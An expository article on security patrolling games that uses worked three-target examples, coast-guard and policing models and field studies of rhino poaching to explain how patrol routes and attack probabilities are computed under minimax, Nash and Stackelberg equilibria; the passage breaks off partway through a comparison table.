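# Security patrolling games with routing constraints: computing patrol routes and attack probabilities in equilibrium

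## The patrolling problem and the game behind it

A security patrolling game is a mathematical model of patrol planning against an opponent who can watch and adapt. The *defender* plans patrols with limited vehicles, people or time. The *attacker* chooses which of several targets to attack, or the probability of attacking each one. A limit on distance or shift length prevents the defender from visiting every target on one patrol, so some target is always unguarded. Solving the game means finding how often the defender should use each possible route and how often a rational attacker would attack each target in response.

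Alpern, Morton and Papadaki (2011) write in *Patrolling games* that "a predictable Patroller is an ineffective one". A person who watches a patrol drive the same route every night for a few weeks learns where it does not go. Driving the best route every night is still fine against fires or burst pipes, which do not react to the patrol.

Some field evidence suggests that attackers do learn. Harmsen, Mbau and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing law enforcement monitoring data and research data suggests an underestimation*, studied Soysambu, a 190 km² conservancy in Kenya where poachers set snares. During the day, 23 rangers patrol on foot. At night, when the poachers are probably most active, four people patrol in two vehicles that can be seen and heard from afar. Of the rangers who gave a view, 19 called the patrol strategy predictable and 6 disagreed. At five spots that the team cleared of snares,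 poachers set new ones within a day to a month. This evidence is mostly rangers' opinions from one site, and Harmsen and colleagues offer their findings only as indications.

The South African evidence rests on more data. *Colluding rhino poachers exploit space–time variation in opportunity and risk* (Kuiper, Olivier and colleagues, 2025) analysed 560 incidents of poaching activity in the Sabi Sand reserve between 2011 and 2021. Poachers worked one region for a while and then moved on. In one period of about two years, they killed ten rhinos inside a circle of 4.4 km radius and seven in the rest of the reserve. They avoided tourist lodges but killed more often near ranger camps, whereas simple deterrence would predict fewer kills there. Kuiper and colleagues, who also had results from internal investigations, take this as a sign that some rangers were helping the syndicates.

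### Three targets and a distance limit

This example has a base O and three targets, A, B and C, with values 10, 6 and 4. The distances are O–A 4, O–B 3, O–C 3, A–B 4, B–C 3 and A–C 6. Each night, one patrol follows a *feasible route*, which is a tour that starts and ends at O and is at most 10 units long. Visiting a target protects it for that night.

| Targets visited | Shortest tour | Length | Feasible? |
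|---|---|---|---|
| A | O–A–O | 8 | yes |
| B | O–B–O | 6 | yes |
| C | O–C–O | 6 | yes |
| B, C | O–B–C–O | 9 | yes |
| A, B | O–A–B–O | 11 | no |
| A, C | O–A–C–O | 13 | no |
| A, B, C | O–A–B–C–O | 14 | no |

The defender can ignore the trips to B alone and C alone, because the tour through both protects both targets and there is no penalty for extra distance within the limit. That leaves {A} and {B,C}, the two *maximal* feasible routes, to which no further target can be added. The trip to A leaves two units of distance unused, which is not enough to add B or C.

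The attacker picks one target. If the patrol is elsewhere, the attacker gains the target's value and the defender loses the same amount; if the patrol protects the target, nobody gains anything. Game theorists call this a *zero-sum* game. The defender's losses are:

| | Attack on A | Attack on B | Attack on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol {A} | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Patrol {B,C} | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A defender who always drives to A loses 6, since the attacker's *best response* (the best action against a given strategy of the other player) is to attack B. A defender who always drives the B–C loop loses 10. So with the best fixed route, the defender loses 6 per attack.

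### Why random patrols need the right odds

A player who chooses one action for certain plays a *pure strategy*. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over actions, here over routes. For any mixture, write $c_i$ for the *coverage probability* of target $i$ (the chance that the night's route protects it), $q_i$ for its *attack probability* and $v_i$ for its value. The expected loss is

$$L = \sum_i q_i \, v_i \, (1 - c_i).$$

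Suppose the defender picks each of the four feasible routes in the table with equal probability. The patrol then reaches A only one night in four, so an attacker who knows this goes to A and expects 7.5, which is worse for the defender than the best fixed route. If the defender drops the two redundant routes and chooses between {A} and {B,C} with equal probability, the attacker expects 5 at A, 3 at B and 2 at C. This is better for the defender than any fixed route, but the patrol still spends too many nights on B and C, because the attacker already prefers A.

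Weighting routes by the value they protect gives the same result here. {A} protects 10 and {B,C} protects 6 + 4 = 10, so each route again has probability 1/2 and the loss is again 5. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues criticize both rules in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, because equal weights ignore that some targets are more attractive and value weights ignore how the attacker reacts to the patrols. They add that people are bad at randomizing by hand and fall into patterns, which is one reason to have a computer pick the route at random.

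Records of past attacks have a similar weakness. Suppose 30% of last year's attacks fell on A and 70% on B. A planner who treats these rates as fixed calculates that {A} leaves an expected loss of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 and {B,C} only 0.3 × 10 = 3, and sends every patrol to B and C. Once the attacker notices, he attacks A and the loss is 10. Much early patrol research treated the rates as fixed. *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2026) reports that the police-allocation models of the 1970s and 1980s assumed known crime rates in each location. This assumption is often realistic for ordinary crime over a short period, as Alpern and colleagues concede, but it fails against a single adversary who plans.

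### Solving the game by hand

Let the defender patrol {A} with probability $p$ and {B,C} otherwise. An attack on A then costs $10(1-p)$ on average, an attack on B costs $6p$ and an attack on C costs $4p$. The attacker will choose whichever is largest, so the defender wants the largest to be as small as possible. Raising $p$ lowers the loss at A and raises it at B. The line for C lies below the line for B at every positive $p$ and never matters. The best point is where the other two cross:

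$$10(1-p) = 6p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{10}{16} = 0.625.$$

The expected loss there is 6 × 0.625 = 3.75. This is the defender's *minimax strategy*, which makes the worst expected loss as small as possible.

Suppose the attacker strikes A with probability $q$ and B otherwise. This earns $6(1-q)$ against {A} and $10q$ against {B,C}. The attacker chooses $q$ to make the smaller of these payoffs as large as possible. This happens when the two are equal, at $q = 6/16 = 0.375$, where each is 3.75. So the attacker strikes A, B and C with probabilities 0.375, 0.625 and 0.

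These two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Against the defender's mixture, the attacker expects 3.75 from attacking A or B and 2.5 from attacking C, so no other choice of target would do better. Against the attacker's mixture, both routes give the defender an expected loss of 3.75, so switching routes would not help. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, prove that in any equilibrium all the actions a player uses do equally well and no unused action does better.

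The two calculations gave the same number because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, the least expected loss that one side can guarantee equals the greatest expected gain that the other side can guarantee. The defender therefore does not need to hide the odds. An attacker who knows that the patrol goes to A on five nights out of eight still cannot expect more than 3.75. When the players value targets differently, the theorem may no longer apply, and the choice of equilibrium concept starts to matter.

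The equilibrium also assumes that the attacker doesn't know which route was drawn for the night. Mellor and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their own model, where the adversary may know the patrol policy but never the patroller's current location. If a corrupt ranger phones the attacker each evening with the route, the attacker goes to B on the {A} nights and to A on the others, and the expected loss is 0.625 × 6 + 0.375 × 10 = 7.5, double the loss without the leak. The defender would then do better to drive to A every night and lose 6. No choice of probabilities can therefore fix the collusion that Kuiper and colleagues suspect.

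### Why the attacker prefers B and ignores C

The attacker strikes B, worth 6, more often than A, even though A is worth 10. The defender guards A on 62.5% of nights and B on only 37.5%, which makes the two targets equally good to attack. The attacker, in turn, must choose probabilities that leave the defender with no clearly better route. If the attacker split attacks evenly, the defender would always guard A and lose only 3 on average. The attacker therefore strikes A with probability 0.375 and B with probability 0.625, so that the defender's expected loss is the same whichever target is left unguarded, 0.375 × 10 = 0.625 × 6. Equalizing these losses requires a higher attack probability on the less valuable target.

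Karlin and Peres open their book with a game that has the same feature. A player hides either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and an opponent picks a hand and keeps any coins in it. The hider's best plan is to use the left hand two times out of three. If the hider used both hands equally often, the opponent would always pick the right.

The patrol that protects B also protects C, and C is worth less, so the attacker does at least as well by attacking B as by attacking C, whatever the defender does. Game theorists say that B *dominates* C. Raising C's value from 4 to 5.9 would not change the solution, but if it rose above 6, B and C would swap roles.

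The patrol still has to visit C sometimes, because those visits are why the attacker leaves it alone. If the defender drove O–B–O on all the nights now given to the B–C loop, C would go unvisited every night, and an attack there would yield 4, more than the 3.75 available elsewhere. The defender has to include C on at least one in six of the nights now given to the B–C loop.

Alpern and colleagues found the same effect on networks. In one of their examples, an attacker needs three uninterrupted periods in one of six rooms in a row, and the patrol repeats a five-period cycle. The best patrol intercepts an attack with probability 4/11 in the two end rooms and the two middle rooms. The probability is 5/11 in the other two rooms, which the guard has to walk through to reach the ends, and the attacker never attacks there.

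### Three lines of work

Operations researchers came to the subject from *search games*, in which a searcher tries to find a hider quickly. Alpern traces that approach to Rufus Isaacs's 1965 book. The patrolling game of 2011 replaced the hider with an attacker, who picks a node of a network and a time to strike. The attacker needs $m$ consecutive periods at the node to succeed. The patroller walks from node to node and wins by reaching the attacked node during those periods. With $n$ nodes, the patroller can guarantee an interception probability of at least $1/n$ by waiting at a random node. The attacker can keep that probability to at most $m/n$ by striking a random node, because a patrol visits at most $m$ nodes in $m$ periods. The model gives every node the same value and every edge the same length. Alpern and colleagues note that these assumptions are easy to drop, but exact results then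 become hard to get. Later authors added random attack durations, imperfect detection and real travel times.

Computer scientists built a second family, *Stackelberg security games*, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker observes it and responds. This fits a police force whose habits an attacker can study. Ordóñez and colleagues describe two systems that were put into use early. ARMOR randomises checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS assigns US air marshals to international flights. Research continues, and *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) includes wildlife games with ten targets, in which the defender has 169 or 2,704 joint patrol schedules. *A review of attacker-defender games* covers 127 journal articles from 15 years of the wider literature on attacker–defender models.

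Vehicle routing is the study of the best tours for vehicles under limits on distance or load, and such limits make patrols hard to plan. Its standard problems have no adversary. For instance, *Hotspots-based patrol route optimization algorithm for smart policing* estimates crime risk from data, then builds police routes through as many crime-prone areas as possible. This is useful for response times, but it again treats crime rates as fixed. Some tools combine routing with a game. The survey *Poaching Detection Technologies* describes one by Haas and colleagues that generates ranger routes from a Stackelberg model of different types of poacher.

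Li, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Solve Asymmetric Combinatorial-Continuous Zero-Sum Games?*, state the combined problem most directly. Their defender chooses a route within a total distance limit, their attacker chooses a vector of attack probabilities, and each target has a value. They score the defender by the value protected, whereas the example above counts the value lost. They stress that the problem becomes hard as it grows. Even finding the defender's best response to a fixed attacker is, in general, NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. The example above had three targets and seven sets to check, but fifty targets would give about $10^{15}$ sets.

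## Defining the routes, the payoffs and the attacker's choices

A real planner would have to justify the choices made in the three-target example, such as using a single vehicle that must return to base and measuring the payoff by the value lost. Some of these choices barely affect the patrol, but others, especially the payoff, can change it completely.

### Which routes the defender may drive

Because each patrol must return to base, no single route can protect all three targets. If the crew could end its shift anywhere, the path O–C–B–A would protect them all in 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 units, exactly the limit. The defender could use that path every night, lose nothing, and have no reason to randomise.

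Time spent at the targets has a less obvious effect. Suppose a unit of distance takes a unit of time, and the crew needs one more unit to check each target. The trip to A now takes 9 units and a trip to B or C takes 7, but the B–C loop takes 11 and is over the limit. That leaves three routes with one target each. The defender does best with coverage probabilities that make all three targets equally good to attack:

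$$10(1-c_A) = 6(1-c_B) = 4(1-c_C) = L, \qquad c_A + c_B + c_C = 1.$$

The solution is $L = 120/31 \approx 3.87$, with the patrol at A on 19 nights in 31, at B on 11 and at C on one. Losing the B–C loop therefore raises the defender's expected loss by only 0.12 per attack. The equilibrium attack probabilities change far more. The attacker never struck C in the original game, but now the probabilities are 6/31 for A, 10/31 for B and 15/31 for C, because a patrol to B no longer protects C along the way. In this example, a rough travel-time estimate would be good enough for planning patrols but not for predicting where attacks will fall.

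A second vehicle halves the loss in this version, to 1.94. In the original version, it leaves the attacker nothing to gain, since one vehicle can go to A while the other drives the loop.

*Security Routing Games with Multivehicle Chinese Postman Problem* (Hochbaum, Lyu and Ordóñez, 2014) studies trucks with radiation detectors that search a city for nuclear material. A truck must drive along a street block to scan it, so the targets are the *edges* of the street network (the blocks) instead of its *nodes* (the junctions). The defender's action is a set of routes, one for each of $k$ trucks. Every route starts and ends at a common depot, and each truck must finish its driving and scanning within the shift. A truck may also drive along a block without scanning it, which takes less time but doesn't protect the block.

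When the targets are edges, the routing problem changes too. Finding the shortest tour that covers every street at least once is the *Chinese postman problem*, which computers can solve quickly if all streets are two-way. If only some streets need a visit, the problem becomes NP-hard.

Hochbaum and colleagues also describe a mixed case, in which the defender patrols streets and the attacker strikes junctions. They compute a junction's coverage by adding the patrol frequencies of the streets that meet there. This is correct only if no two of those streets are patrolled on the same night, and a vehicle that scans one street into a junction and another out of it always violates that condition. If the same patrol scans two streets at a junction on 60% of nights, the sum is 1.2, but the true coverage probability is 0.6.

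Another approach is to list the permitted routes. Laan (2019), in *Games for the Optimal Deployment of Security Forces*, models a coast guard that looks for illegal fishing. Laan divides the sea into cells and records the routes in a table $b$, where $b_{ij} = 1$ if route $i$ passes through cell $j$ and 0 otherwise. If the defender uses route $i$ with probability $x_i$, the coverage probability of cell $j$ is $c_j = \sum_i x_i b_{ij}$. The table for the three-target example has two rows, (1, 0, 0) for the trip to A and (0, 1, 1) for the B–C loop. A table is practical for a coast guard with a few standing routes, such as the nine in Laan's worked example. A distance limit defines the routes by a rule instead, which gives the defender more freedom but can allow far too many routes to list.

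### Required visits

Regulations may also oblige a coast guard to visit certain waters a minimum number of times. A defender who draws routes at random cannot promise this, so Laan asks for it with high probability. The model first appeared in *Security Games with Probabilistic Constraints on the Agent’s Strategy* (2017). If the defender draws a route independently on each of $N$ days, the number of visits $X_j$ to cell $j$ follows a binomial distribution, and the requirement for at least $m_j$ visits is

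$$P(X_j \ge m_j) = \sum_{k=m_j}^{N} \binom{N}{k} c_j^{\,k} (1-c_j)^{N-k} \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon.$$

To make at least 40 visits in 100 days with 95% certainty, the patrol needs a coverage probability of about 0.48. At 0.40, it would miss the quota almost half the time.

Applying this quota to all three targets in the example raises the worst expected loss from 3.75 to 4.8. B and C need a patrol with probability 0.48, so A gets one on at most 52% of nights instead of 62.5%.

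The chance of meeting every quota at once is harder to calculate, because one route often serves several cells. Laan therefore adds up the chances of missing each quota and keeps the sum below $\varepsilon$. This is safe but sometimes too strict. If the defender in the example splits the nights evenly, each target has a 1.8% chance of ending below 40 visits, and the three chances add up to 5.3%, just over the limit. But B and C always miss together, and A cannot miss in the same 100 nights, so the real chance of any miss is 3.5%. The simplification did little harm in Laan's random test cases, where the upper and lower bounds on the game's value differed by 0.8% to 2.2% on average.

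The period over which a quota applies mattered more. Laan's worked example has 12 cells and two sets of values for the attacker, as two seasons might produce, each lasting 100 days. Without quotas, the attacker's expected gain averages 1.34 per day. Laan then required 30 visits per season to each of four cells and 10 to each of the others. When the defender had to meet these quotas separately in each season, the attacker's average gain rose to 1.69. When the defender had to meet the doubled quotas over the full 200 days, it rose only to 1.35, because the defender could make most of the required visits to a cell in the season when that cell was worth guarding anyway.

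Laan also let the defender choose new odds each day, based on the visits still required. This reduced the loss compared with fixed odds, but with 12 cells, ten required visits to each and two seasons, there are about six trillion possible situations, so Laan uses an approximation. The attacker in this model also knows how many visits are still required. This is the cautious assumption, because a defender who must still visit one cell five times in the last week has become predictable.

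### What each outcome is worth

Hochbaum and colleagues describe each target $j$ with four numbers. If the attack succeeds, the attacker receives a reward $R^a_j$ and the defender a penalty $P^d_j$. If the patrol prevents it, the attacker receives a penalty $P^a_j$ and the defender a reward $R^d_j$. Each side must prefer its own success, so $R^a_j > P^a_j$ and $R^d_j > P^d_j$. For an attack on target $j$, the expected payoffs are

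$$\text{defender: } c_j R^d_j + (1-c_j)P^d_j, \qquad \text{attacker: } (1-c_j)R^a_j + c_j P^a_j.$$

The game is zero-sum when $R^a_j = -P^d_j$ and $P^a_j = -R^d_j$ for every target. In the three-target example, $R^a_j = v_j$, $P^d_j = -v_j$ and $P^a_j = R^d_j = 0$.

Separate payoffs for the defender and the attacker are useful when the two sides value targets differently. A reserve may value a rhino far above what a poacher earns from the horn. If the attacker in the example values A at only 5, while the defender still loses 10 there, the attacker prefers B once the patrol guards A on more than 5 nights in 11. The defender can use this to steer attacks away from A.

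A penalty for getting caught also changes the optimal patrol probabilities. In Laan's introductory example, a fisherman earns 3 in one area or 5 in another and loses 1 if the coast guard catches him. The coast guard should patrol the poorer area with probability 2/5 and the richer one with probability 3/5, which gives it an expected loss of 1.4. Without the penalty, the probabilities would be 3/8 and 5/8 and the expected loss 1.875.

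Now suppose that every capture in the three-target example costs the attacker $f$ and earns the defender the same amount. The defender goes to A with probability

$$p = \frac{10+f}{16+2f},$$

which moves from 0.625 towards one half as $f$ grows. At $f = 2$ the loss is 2.8. Above about 7.75, even the best attack has a negative expected payoff. Whether this matters depends on whether the attacker can stay at home, so Hochbaum and colleagues suggest adding a dummy target that stands for not attacking at all. Without one, the model forces the attacker to keep making attacks that lose money.

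Patrols may also miss an attacker in a cell they visit. Laan gives each cell a detection probability $d_j$, so on days when a patrol passes through, the attacker still collects an average share $1-d_j$ of the cell's value. With $d_j = 0.9$ everywhere, the defender in the three-target example goes to A on 65.3% of nights and loses 4.13.

Numbers taken from crime records need care. For a test on downtown Santiago, with 119 junctions and 203 streets, Hochbaum and colleagues set a thief's reward at an unprotected junction to the average amount stolen per theft there. The penalty at a protected junction was the total amount stolen there over three years. Take a junction with $n$ recorded thefts of average size $w$. The thief expects

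$$w(1-c) - n\,w\,c = w\,\bigl(1-(n+1)c\bigr),$$

which falls to zero at $c = 1/(n+1)$. A junction with a single recorded theft needs protection half of the time to reach that point, and a junction with 99 thefts needs it one day in a hundred. With these payoffs, the busiest crime spots need the least patrolling, which can hardly be what a police force wants.

### What the attacker may choose

In the simplest models the attacker picks one target. Laan notes that an attacker who strikes once in the morning and once in the afternoon fits the same framework if each action is a pair of cells. The attacker in *Patrol Security Game* (2024) also chooses when to attack and for how long.

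Li and colleagues let the attacker set the attack probability $q_i$ of every target $i$. For a route $R$ within their distance limit, the defender's utility is the expected value that the patrol protects:

$$U(R, q) = \sum_{i \in R} q_i v_i.$$

The game is zero-sum, so the attacker tries to minimize $U$. It belongs to a wider class of games in which one player chooses from a finite but very large set, such as a set of routes, and the other chooses from an infinite set that is compact (closed and bounded). In these games, the payoff varies continuously with the second player's choice.

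Some compact sets of attack vectors make poor games. Suppose each $q_i$ may be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An attacker who wants to minimise protected value then sets every $q_i$ to zero, so no attacks take place and every route protects zero value. This attack vector forms an equilibrium with any patrol strategy. The proof by Li and colleagues that games in their class have an equilibrium therefore does not rule out such a useless answer.

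Expected loss fails in the opposite way on the same set. An attacker who maximises $\sum_i q_i v_i (1-c_i)$ sets every $q_i$ to one, because raising any $q_i$ never lowers the sum. The defender then only has to find the route that protects the most value, which is an ordinary routing problem. In the example, {A} and {B,C} both protect 10, so the defender loses 10 whatever probabilities it assigns to the two routes. If C were worth 5 instead of 4, the defender would drive the B–C loop every night.

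So the attacker needs a budget, usually $\sum_i q_i = 1$, meaning one attack per night. Under protected value the budget must be an equality, since "at most 1" would again allow the attacker to do nothing. Under expected loss, the equality and the inequality give the same result.

With this budget, letting the attacker choose from an infinite set of vectors adds nothing to the simpler game. Both payoffs are linear in $q$, so the attacker has a best response that puts all the probability on one target. Choosing the vector (0.375, 0.625, 0) gives the same expected payoffs as drawing one target with those probabilities. The continuous choice matters only if the payoffs are nonlinear in $q$, for example if repeated attacks on one target bring diminishing returns.

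The best patrol depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker strikes two different targets each night and the losses add up, the defender should guard A on 71.4% of nights instead of 62.5%, and loses 3.57 per attack. With three attacks a night, the attacker hits every target, and randomising again has no value.

A planner with records might instead assume that the attacker can shift each attack probability only a limited distance from an estimate. Suppose the estimate comes from the earlier records, with 30% of attacks on A and 70% on B, and the probabilities must still sum to 1. If each probability can shift by at most 5 percentage points, the defender should never visit A, and the expected loss is at most 3.5. If each can shift by 10 points, the defender should guard A on 62.5% of nights, exactly as if there were no records. The best patrol changes at 7.5 points, where the attacker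 can just reach the equilibrium probability of 37.5% for A. In this small game, the records either determine the patrol completely or have no effect on it, depending on a tolerance that the planner has to guess.

### Protected value or expected loss

Protected value and expected loss lead to different patrols even when the defender's probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the defender goes to A with probability $p$. The expected protected value is then $10p$ if the attack is on A, $6(1-p)$ if it is on B and $4(1-p)$ if it is on C. The attacker picks the target with the smallest value. Since $4(1-p)$ is never more than $6(1-p)$, the defender does best where $10p = 4(1-p)$, which gives $p = 2/7$.

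| | Defender maximises protected value | Defender minimises expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with a patrol at A | 28.6% | 62.5% |
| Equilibrium attack probabilities (A, B, C) | 28.6%, 0%, 71.4% | 37.5%, 62.5%, 0% |
| Protected value the defender can guarantee | 2.86 | 1.50 |
| Worst expected loss | 7.14 | 3.75 |

The protected-value patrol leaves the most valuable target, A, unguarded on five nights out of seven. An attacker who cares about gains goes to A and expects 10 × 5/7 = 7.14, nearly double the loss of 3.75 that the defender could have guaranteed. That is worse than the 6 from driving to A every night, and about as bad as picking one of the four feasible routes at random. The planner would not foresee this from the equilibrium, where the attacker mostly strikes C and causes an expected loss of only 2.86.

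The two payoffs are closely related. For any attack vector,

$$\underbrace{\sum_i q_i v_i (1-c_i)}_{\text{expected loss}} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_i q_i v_i}_{\text{value under attack}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_i q_i v_i c_i}_{\text{protected value}}.$$

Against a fixed attack vector, the route that protects the most value also loses the least, because the defender cannot change the total value under attack. The two payoffs are still not interchangeable, because the attacker does control that total. Moving an attack from A to C cuts it from 10 to 4, which hurts an attacker who wants gains but suits one who only wants the patrol to have little to protect. Under protected value, a successful attack on A is worth no more to the attacker than a successful attack on C, since the patrol protects nothing in either case.

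The less C is worth, the more often the protected-value patrol visits it. If C were worth 1, that patrol would visit A on only one night in eleven, and the worst expected loss would be 9.09. Adding a dummy target worth zero does no harm under expected loss, but under protected value the attacker always chooses it, so every patrol scores zero and the game can't rank them.

The two payoffs are equivalent when the value under attack is constant, such as when all targets have the same value and the attack probabilities sum to 1. Protected value could also be the right payoff for an unusual opponent, such as a syndicate that wants a ranger unit to look useless and lose its funding. For thieves, poachers or terrorists, who want the attack to succeed, expected loss fits better.

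The correction is small. Subtracting the value under attack from the utility of Li and colleagues gives

$$\sum_{i \in R} q_i v_i - \sum_i q_i v_i = -\sum_{i \notin R} q_i v_i,$$

which is the expected loss with a minus sign. The defender's side of the computation stays the same. Against a fixed attack vector, the defender still has to find the route within the distance limit that collects the most value, with $q_i v_i$ as the prize at target $i$. This is the *orienteering problem*, and RL4CO, a software library for training AI models on routing problems, includes it ready-made, with a cap on path length. Only the attacker's best response changes. Under protected value, the attacker goes where $v_i c_i$ is smallest; under expected loss, where $v_i(1-c_i)$ is largest.

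## Choosing an equilibrium concept

Expected loss measures how bad each outcome is, but the planner must still assume something about how the attacker chooses, above all whether the attacker can learn the patrol probabilities before striking.

### Three definitions

Let $x$ be the defender's mixed strategy over feasible routes. Let $U_d(x,i)$ and $U_a(x,i)$ be the defender's and the attacker's expected payoffs if the attacker chooses target $i$. For a vector $q$ of attack probabilities, let $U_d(x,q) = \sum_i q_i U_d(x,i)$, and define $U_a(x,q)$ the same way.

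In terms of these payoffs, the defender's minimax strategy solves

$$\max_x \min_i U_d(x,i).$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(x^*, q^*)$ with

$$U_d(x^*,q^*) \ge U_d(x,q^*) \ \text{ for all } x, \qquad U_a(x^*,q^*) \ge U_a(x^*,q) \ \text{ for all } q.$$

In a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, the defender commits to $x$ first. The attacker observes $x$ and attacks a target $i(x)$ that maximises $U_a(x,i)$, breaking ties in the defender's favour. The defender chooses $x$ to maximise $U_d(x,i(x))$.

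| Concept | What the attacker knows | Whose payoffs the defender needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | Anything short of the night's route | Only the defender's own |
| Nash | Both players' payoffs, but not the patrol probabilities | The attacker's |
| Strong Stackelberg | The patrol probabilities | Both players' |

Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, argues that the Stackelberg model fits only when the attacker watches the patrols. Plainclothes police are hard to watch, and some malware never studies its target's past behaviour. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out a weakness of the Nash model. An attacker who cannot see the patrol probabilities must know what the defender values to work them out, while an attacker who can watch only has to count patrols. These concepts also assume that the attacker never makes mistakes,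 an assumption that quantal-response models drop.

### Why the choice does not matter in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, an attacker who observes $x$ strikes the target where the defender's expected loss is highest. A defender who commits first therefore chooses $x$ to minimize this maximum loss, which is a minimax strategy. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, the defender's expected loss is the same whichever one the attacker strikes.

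Nash equilibrium takes one more step. Write $L$ for the expected loss and let $(x^*,q^*)$ be a Nash equilibrium with loss $V$. The attacker cannot do better than $V$ against $x^*$, so no target costs the defender more than $V$. The defender cannot do better than $V$ against $q^*$ either. For any other strategy $x$,

$$\max_i L(x,i) \;\ge\; L(x,q^*) \;\ge\; V = \max_i L(x^*,i),$$

so $x^*$ is a minimax strategy. Conversely, von Neumann's theorem supplies an attack vector that holds every patrol strategy to a loss of at least $V$, and this vector forms a Nash equilibrium with any minimax strategy.

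In the three-target example, the patrol thus goes to A on 62.5% of nights under all three concepts, for a loss of 3.75. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors. Announcing that you will play each move a third of the time neither helps nor hurts you, but if you announce that you will play rock, your opponent can win by playing paper.

### When commitment pays

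Outside zero-sum games, committing first can be worth a lot. Korzhyk and colleagues use a standard example, in which the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move at the same time, the row player does better with a whatever the column player does. The column player knows this and picks c, so each gets 1. If the row player instead commits to b first, the column player's best reply is d, and the row player gets 2. The row player does even better by committing to play a with probability 0.49 and b with probability 0.51. The column player then expects 0.49 from c and 0.51 from d, so it picks d, and the row player expects 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the two probabilities approach one half, the row player's expected payoff approaches 2.5. At exactly one half,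 the column player is indifferent between c and d, and the equilibrium assumes that it picks d.

The row player gains by playing something that is not a best response. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives this as the reason a defender may want to commit, since a patrol that looks wasteful against today's attacks can move them somewhere less harmful. Merely promising to play b would not work, because the row player would always want to switch back to a and the column player would expect that. A patrol force makes its commitment credible by drawing routes from the same probabilities every night.

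A defender who commits to the best mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium if the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor. The defender can always commit to its Nash equilibrium strategy, and the attacker then picks whichever of its best responses is best for the defender.

### Patrols against an attacker with different values

In the earlier example, the reserve loses 10 at A but the attacker gains 5, while at B and C the two sides' values are equal. If the patrol goes to A with probability $p$, the attacker expects $5(1-p)$ at A and $6p$ at B. These payoffs are equal when $p = 5/11$, which means the patrol goes to A on about 45% of nights.

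To find the Stackelberg strategy, the defender computes the best patrol that makes the attacker choose each target, then picks the one with the smallest loss. The attacker prefers A only if $p \le 5/11$, and then the defender loses at least 10 × 6/11 = 5.45. The attacker prefers B if $p \ge 5/11$, and then the defender loses $6p$, which is at least 2.73. No patrol makes C the attacker's best target. The defender therefore sets $p = 5/11$ and expects an attack on B. In practice, the defender would set $p = 0.46$, so that the attacker strictly prefers B (expecting 2.76 there and 2.70 at A), and the defender would lose 2.76.

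The Nash equilibrium has the same patrol, $p = 5/11$, but different attack probabilities. They must leave the defender indifferent between the two routes, which requires 0.375 on A and 0.625 on B. The defender then loses 3.75. So the defender should patrol the same way whether or not the attacker is watching, but loses less if the attacker is. The zero-sum answer of 62.5% also loses 3.75 against an attacker who observes it, because it guards A more than needed, given how much this attacker values A.

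Korzhyk and colleagues explain why the Stackelberg and Nash patrols agree. They first prove that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff, regardless of the defender's own losses. They call this strategy minimax too, but it minimises the attacker's maximum gain rather than the defender's maximum loss, and the two differ here (45% against 62.5%).

The proof replaces the game with a zero-sum one in which the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. In the example, this gives a game with values 5, 6 and 4, where the attacker strikes A with probability 6/11 and B with probability 5/11. In the original game, the defender values A twice as much as the attacker does and B equally. Halving the probability on A and rescaling both to sum to 1 gives 3/8 and 5/8, the Nash attack probabilities found above. This adjustment doesn't change which route is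 best for the defender, so the same patrol is in equilibrium in both games.

Nash equilibria in these games are therefore interchangeable, meaning that any defender strategy from one equilibrium forms an equilibrium with any attacker strategy from another. So the defender does not risk choosing a strategy from the wrong equilibrium. The attacker's payoff is the same in all equilibria, although the defender's may vary.

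### The subset condition

Korzhyk and colleagues show that the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy if a patrol that can protect a set of targets can instead protect any subset of that set. The defender can then lower the coverage of one target without changing the coverage of the others.

Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose a Stackelberg patrol gives the attacker more than the smallest best payoff that any patrol allows. Take the patrol that achieves this smallest payoff, and lower its coverage of the targets the attacker favours under the Stackelberg patrol until they are all slightly more attractive than the rest. The attacker still favours the same targets, but each now has more coverage than in the Stackelberg patrol. The defender is better off, so the original patrol could not have been a Stackelberg patrol.

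Route games meet the condition if a patrol protects only the targets where it stops. Skipping a stop never lengthens a tour, since the crew can drive the same roads without inspecting that target. In the three-target example, the crew can take the B–C loop and check only B, or stay at the base and check nothing. The radiation trucks of Hochbaum and colleagues also meet the condition, because a truck may drive along a block without scanning it.

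The condition can fail if passing a target protects it automatically, as a marked police car might. Korzhyk and colleagues give the example of air marshals, who have to fly a complete tour and protect every flight on it. Marshals could travel as ordinary passengers on some legs, but this would satisfy the condition only if the attacker believed that they would not intervene in a hijacking.

A variant of the three-target example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the road from O to B is one-way out of the base and the road from C to O is one-way back into it, so that the loop O–B–C–O is the only feasible tour that reaches B or C. Suppose also that the attacker gains 8 at C but loses 2 if caught there, while the other values are still 5 at A and 6 at B. If the patrol drives the loop with probability $y$, the attacker's expected payoff is $5y$ at A, $6(1-y)$ at B and $8 - 10y$ at C.

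| | Patrol protects everything it passes | Crew may skip the check at C |
|---|---|---|
| Nights on the loop, Stackelberg | 50% | 54.5% |
| Nights on the loop, Nash | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Target attacked, Stackelberg | C | C |
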